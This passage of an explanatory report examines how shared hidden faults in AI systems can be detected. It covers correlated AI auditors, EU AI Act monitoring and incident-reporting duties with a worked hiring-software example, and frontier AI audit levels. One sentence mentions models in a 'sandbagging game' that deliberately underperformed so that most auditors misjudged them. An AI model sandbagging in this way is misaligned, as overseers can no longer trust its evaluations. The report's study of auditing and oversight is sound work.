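Only one value is based on a measurement, which found that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. The formula used for patients from the same hospital gives 9/(1 + 8ρ) = 2, so the correlation ρ between the judges is about 0.44. Ghanem and Al-Bander convert this to a β of 0.46, about ten times the top of the range for diverse electronics. But those judges were rating text, and nobody has shown that auditors looking for faults have the same correlation.

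Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that adding auditors from the same family soon stops helping. This conclusion depends on the beta-factor model, in which every such auditor misses some of the same faults. With a β of 0.46, nine auditors would all miss 4.6% of faults. A difficulty model that fits the same data on pairs gives only 0.9%, and that figure keeps falling as auditors are added. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this objection, which they credit to a critic named Toeda, and note that only panels of three or more can distinguish the two models.

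Researchers could measure the correlation by planting known faults in a model and giving the same cases to several auditors from its own family and several from other families. Until they do, a company has good reason to choose an auditor from a different family, but no reliable figure for how much this helps.

For some tasks, a company can use a fixed program instead of a second model. A program that compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record is unaffected by a false explanation in a supplier's note, but it can still share a fault with the agent if both receive the same incomplete records. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company that had to exclude 82 web addresses from its records because its tool might have read only part of each page. For 74 of them, the tool had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. Any auditor that relied on those records, whatever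 model it used, would have missed a fault in the part the tool had not read.

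## The EU AI Act: legal duties to monitor systems after sale

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, these include AI for hiring, education and credit scoring (Annex III of the Act) and AI safety components in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices (Annex I). The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must keep monitoring it after the sale. This duty could help with a product like Epic's sepsis model, because each hospital sees only its own missed cases.

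### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. The Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the Omnibus postponed only part of the Act: the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) must do. The chapter on monitoring and incident reports has formally applied since 2 August 2026. This probably has little practical effect, because a provider can hardly be required to report on high-risk systems before the rules that define them apply.

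Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore buy screening software in 2026 and use it for years without these duties applying to anyone. The exemption is poorly suited to latent faults because they remain in a product until someone changes it.

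The Commission is also late with its guidance on serious incidents. It published a draft, with a reporting template, in September 2025, about eight weeks after the final version was due. The final version had still not appeared in summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. By then, only a limited number of member states had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, which will include a template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

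### Monitoring plans and incident reports

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires a provider to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. A provider that only waits for complaints does not meet this standard. Monitoring should be proportionate to the risk, and the provider must include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The data may come from deployers or other sources, but Article 72 does not itself oblige deployers to supply it.

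The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, inform the provider "where relevant", and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the national authority and stop using the system.

Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident, or 10 days if somebody has died. The limit is two days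 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach that harms people in several member states.

The provider must then investigate. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the cause. This rule is useful for software because an update can remove the only running copies of the faulty version.

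### One fault at forty employers

Suppose forty employers in six countries use the same program to screen job applications. The program has a hidden fault. If a CV lists parental leave as a separate entry, the program treats the leave as unemployment and lowers the applicant's score. At each employer, two rejected applicants complain in a year, while a program without faults would draw an average of one complaint.

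| Whose complaints are counted | Expected from sound software | Actual | Chance of at least this many from sound software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 1 | 2 | 26% |
| Seven employers in one country | 7 | 14 | 1.3% |
| All forty employers | 40 | 80 | Less than one in ten million |

The employers hold the CVs, complaints and hiring decisions, which are the best evidence about individual cases. But two complaints are unremarkable and may not look alike. One applicant may allege discrimination against mothers, while another only asks why she was rejected. An employer that deletes its logs after six months will also have lost the records of the year's earlier cases by the time anyone looks for a pattern.

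The provider can best pool the evidence, because it knows every customer and which version each one runs. But it depends on employers to pass complaints on. If they pass on a quarter, the provider receives 20 complaints, compared with the 10 it would expect from sound software. Sound software would produce at least 20 by chance only about 0.3% of the time. That is enough to justify an investigation, if the provider knows that 10 is normal.

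National authorities may receive no incident reports. A wrongly rejected application is a serious incident only if it breaches a law such as the ban on sex discrimination, and a single rejection seldom proves a breach. Somebody therefore has to notice a pattern across rejections before reporting them, but the authorities can't do this without the reports. The two-day deadline for reporting widespread infringements has the same weakness, because nobody can report a breach across several countries until somebody has connected the cases.

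National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any report they receive. The Commission could then combine the six countries' reports, but only if those reports identify the product and version consistently.

Once someone suspects that parental leave affects the scores, testing for it takes little work. The tester gives the program pairs of CVs that differ only in the leave entry and compares the scores. A few dozen pairs on one copy would be enough to answer the question for all forty employers.

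### How one country's finding reaches every copy

*Article 74* of the Act entitles an investigating authority to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data sets, where the authority needs them for its work. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and if tests based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The article does not mention a trained model's weights. If the program learned from past hiring decisions to mark down parental leave, the source code would look normal, and the training data would be a better place to search.

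The European Commission's *Article 79* requires the authority, if it finds that the system breaks the rules, to order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the problem extends beyond its own country, the authority must also inform the Commission and the other member states. The provider must correct every affected copy in the Union, so a finding in one country can protect applicants at all forty employers.

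If the provider does not act, the authority can restrict or ban the product in its own country. Other authorities and the Commission then normally have three months to object. If none objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate action in their own markets.

The reporting route is different if the provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model the program runs on. The Commission's AI Office alone then supervises the provider and receives its incident reports directly, under the European Commission's *Article 75*, so one office would see the reports from all six countries. Whether one office receives all the evidence therefore depends partly on company ownership, which is unrelated to the fault.

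### Evaluating the model underneath

The Commission also supervises general-purpose models, such as the large language models that other companies build products on. Its enforcement powers over the developers of these models began on 2 August 2026 and are separate from the postponed rules for high-risk systems. On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

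One such evaluation can be relevant to many products, because a fault in a base model can persist in everything built on it. Suppose ten companies build screening programs on one model, and each sells its program to forty employers. Each company can pool complaints only from its own forty customers. If the base model marks down CVs that mention parental leave, testing it with paired CVs would give all ten companies a reason to check their products. Each would still have to test its own product, because further training or different instructions could have removed the fault or made it worse.

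The Commission might never run that test. It makes requests to check whether developers meet their obligations, which for the most advanced models concern systemic risks, meaning harm on a very large scale. A slight bias in ranking CVs may not qualify. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for that information. The office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

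Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents. The draft guidance on high-risk systems does not cover this separate duty (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). A fault that appears in both a model and a product could therefore lead to two sets of reports in different formats.

### Continuous monitoring of self-driving cars

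A UN body adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system and to continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). The regulation on approving vehicles was not yet final; the United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and will treat it as adopted unless countries object within six months of the notice.

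This approach suits shared faults well because the manufacturer can pool data from every car, including data on failures that US crash-reporting rules did not cover, such as Waymo's school bus violations. The approach would still need outside evidence, such as recordings from the buses, of failures that the cars do not detect. Much will depend on how in-service monitoring is implemented in practice, which was still on a list of remaining work in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

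### Independent audits of AI developers

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An outside auditor may find a fault that the developer has not looked for or has preferred not to find. But when a fault begins at a random time, the next annual audit is six months away on average. Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 lasted about six weeks in total, so an annual audit would probably have found them only in the company's records, after it had repaired them.

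Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that audit reports state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that a finding lapse when those conditions change. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a review, and automated checks would monitor a model's behaviour and configuration for changes. Such checks could have caught Anthropic's misconfigured servers if they had covered the affected server pools.

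The proposal grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors examine one system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They say the leading companies should soon move to AAL-2, where auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. An AAL-1 audit could easily miss a deliberate deception like Volkswagen's defeat device, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

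Depending on the level, auditors might see a model's internals, its training process and records of the company's decisions, and interview the company's staff. This would help them find latent faults, though auditors with access to internals still misjudged most of the models in the sandbagging game. Because they would be auditing the developer of the underlying model, they might never see the eighty complaints about the screening program, which would be in the files of employers, the customers of the developer's customers.

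### Cost, secrecy and under-reporting

Brundage and colleagues accept that audits are costly, that the cost rises with the level of assurance, and that automation can remove only part of it. The burden is heaviest for small providers, so the Omnibus extends some simplified requirements to companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to €150 million.

The forty employers could share the cost of a single test of the screening program, but the cost of collecting complaints grows with the number of customers.

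Secrecy is also a reasonable concern, since training data and source code can be valuable and CVs contain personal information. The AI Act lets authorities demand source code only as a last resort and requires them to keep what they obtain confidential. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and with the specialists they hire to test their security. The provider in the forty-employer example would need only the number of applications and complaints for each version to detect the pattern, not the CVs. But confidentiality also means that an employer with two complaints may never learn that thirty-nine others have the same problem.

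Under-reporting is harder to solve. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about when an incident counts as serious, and companies may well set different thresholds. A provider also has little commercial reason to treat an unclear case as a breach of the law. The best reply is that Article 72 also requires providers to look for problems themselves, and that they must report a serious incident even if a causal link to their system is only reasonably likely. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of "potentially harmful patterns" as the first aim.

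For that warning to work, authorities also need exposure figures. Article 73 does not require them, but the Commission could include them in the template for monitoring plans. Providers would then record the number of applications and complaints for each version, and authorities could request the figures and compare screening programs, even if nobody had classed any rejection as a serious incident.
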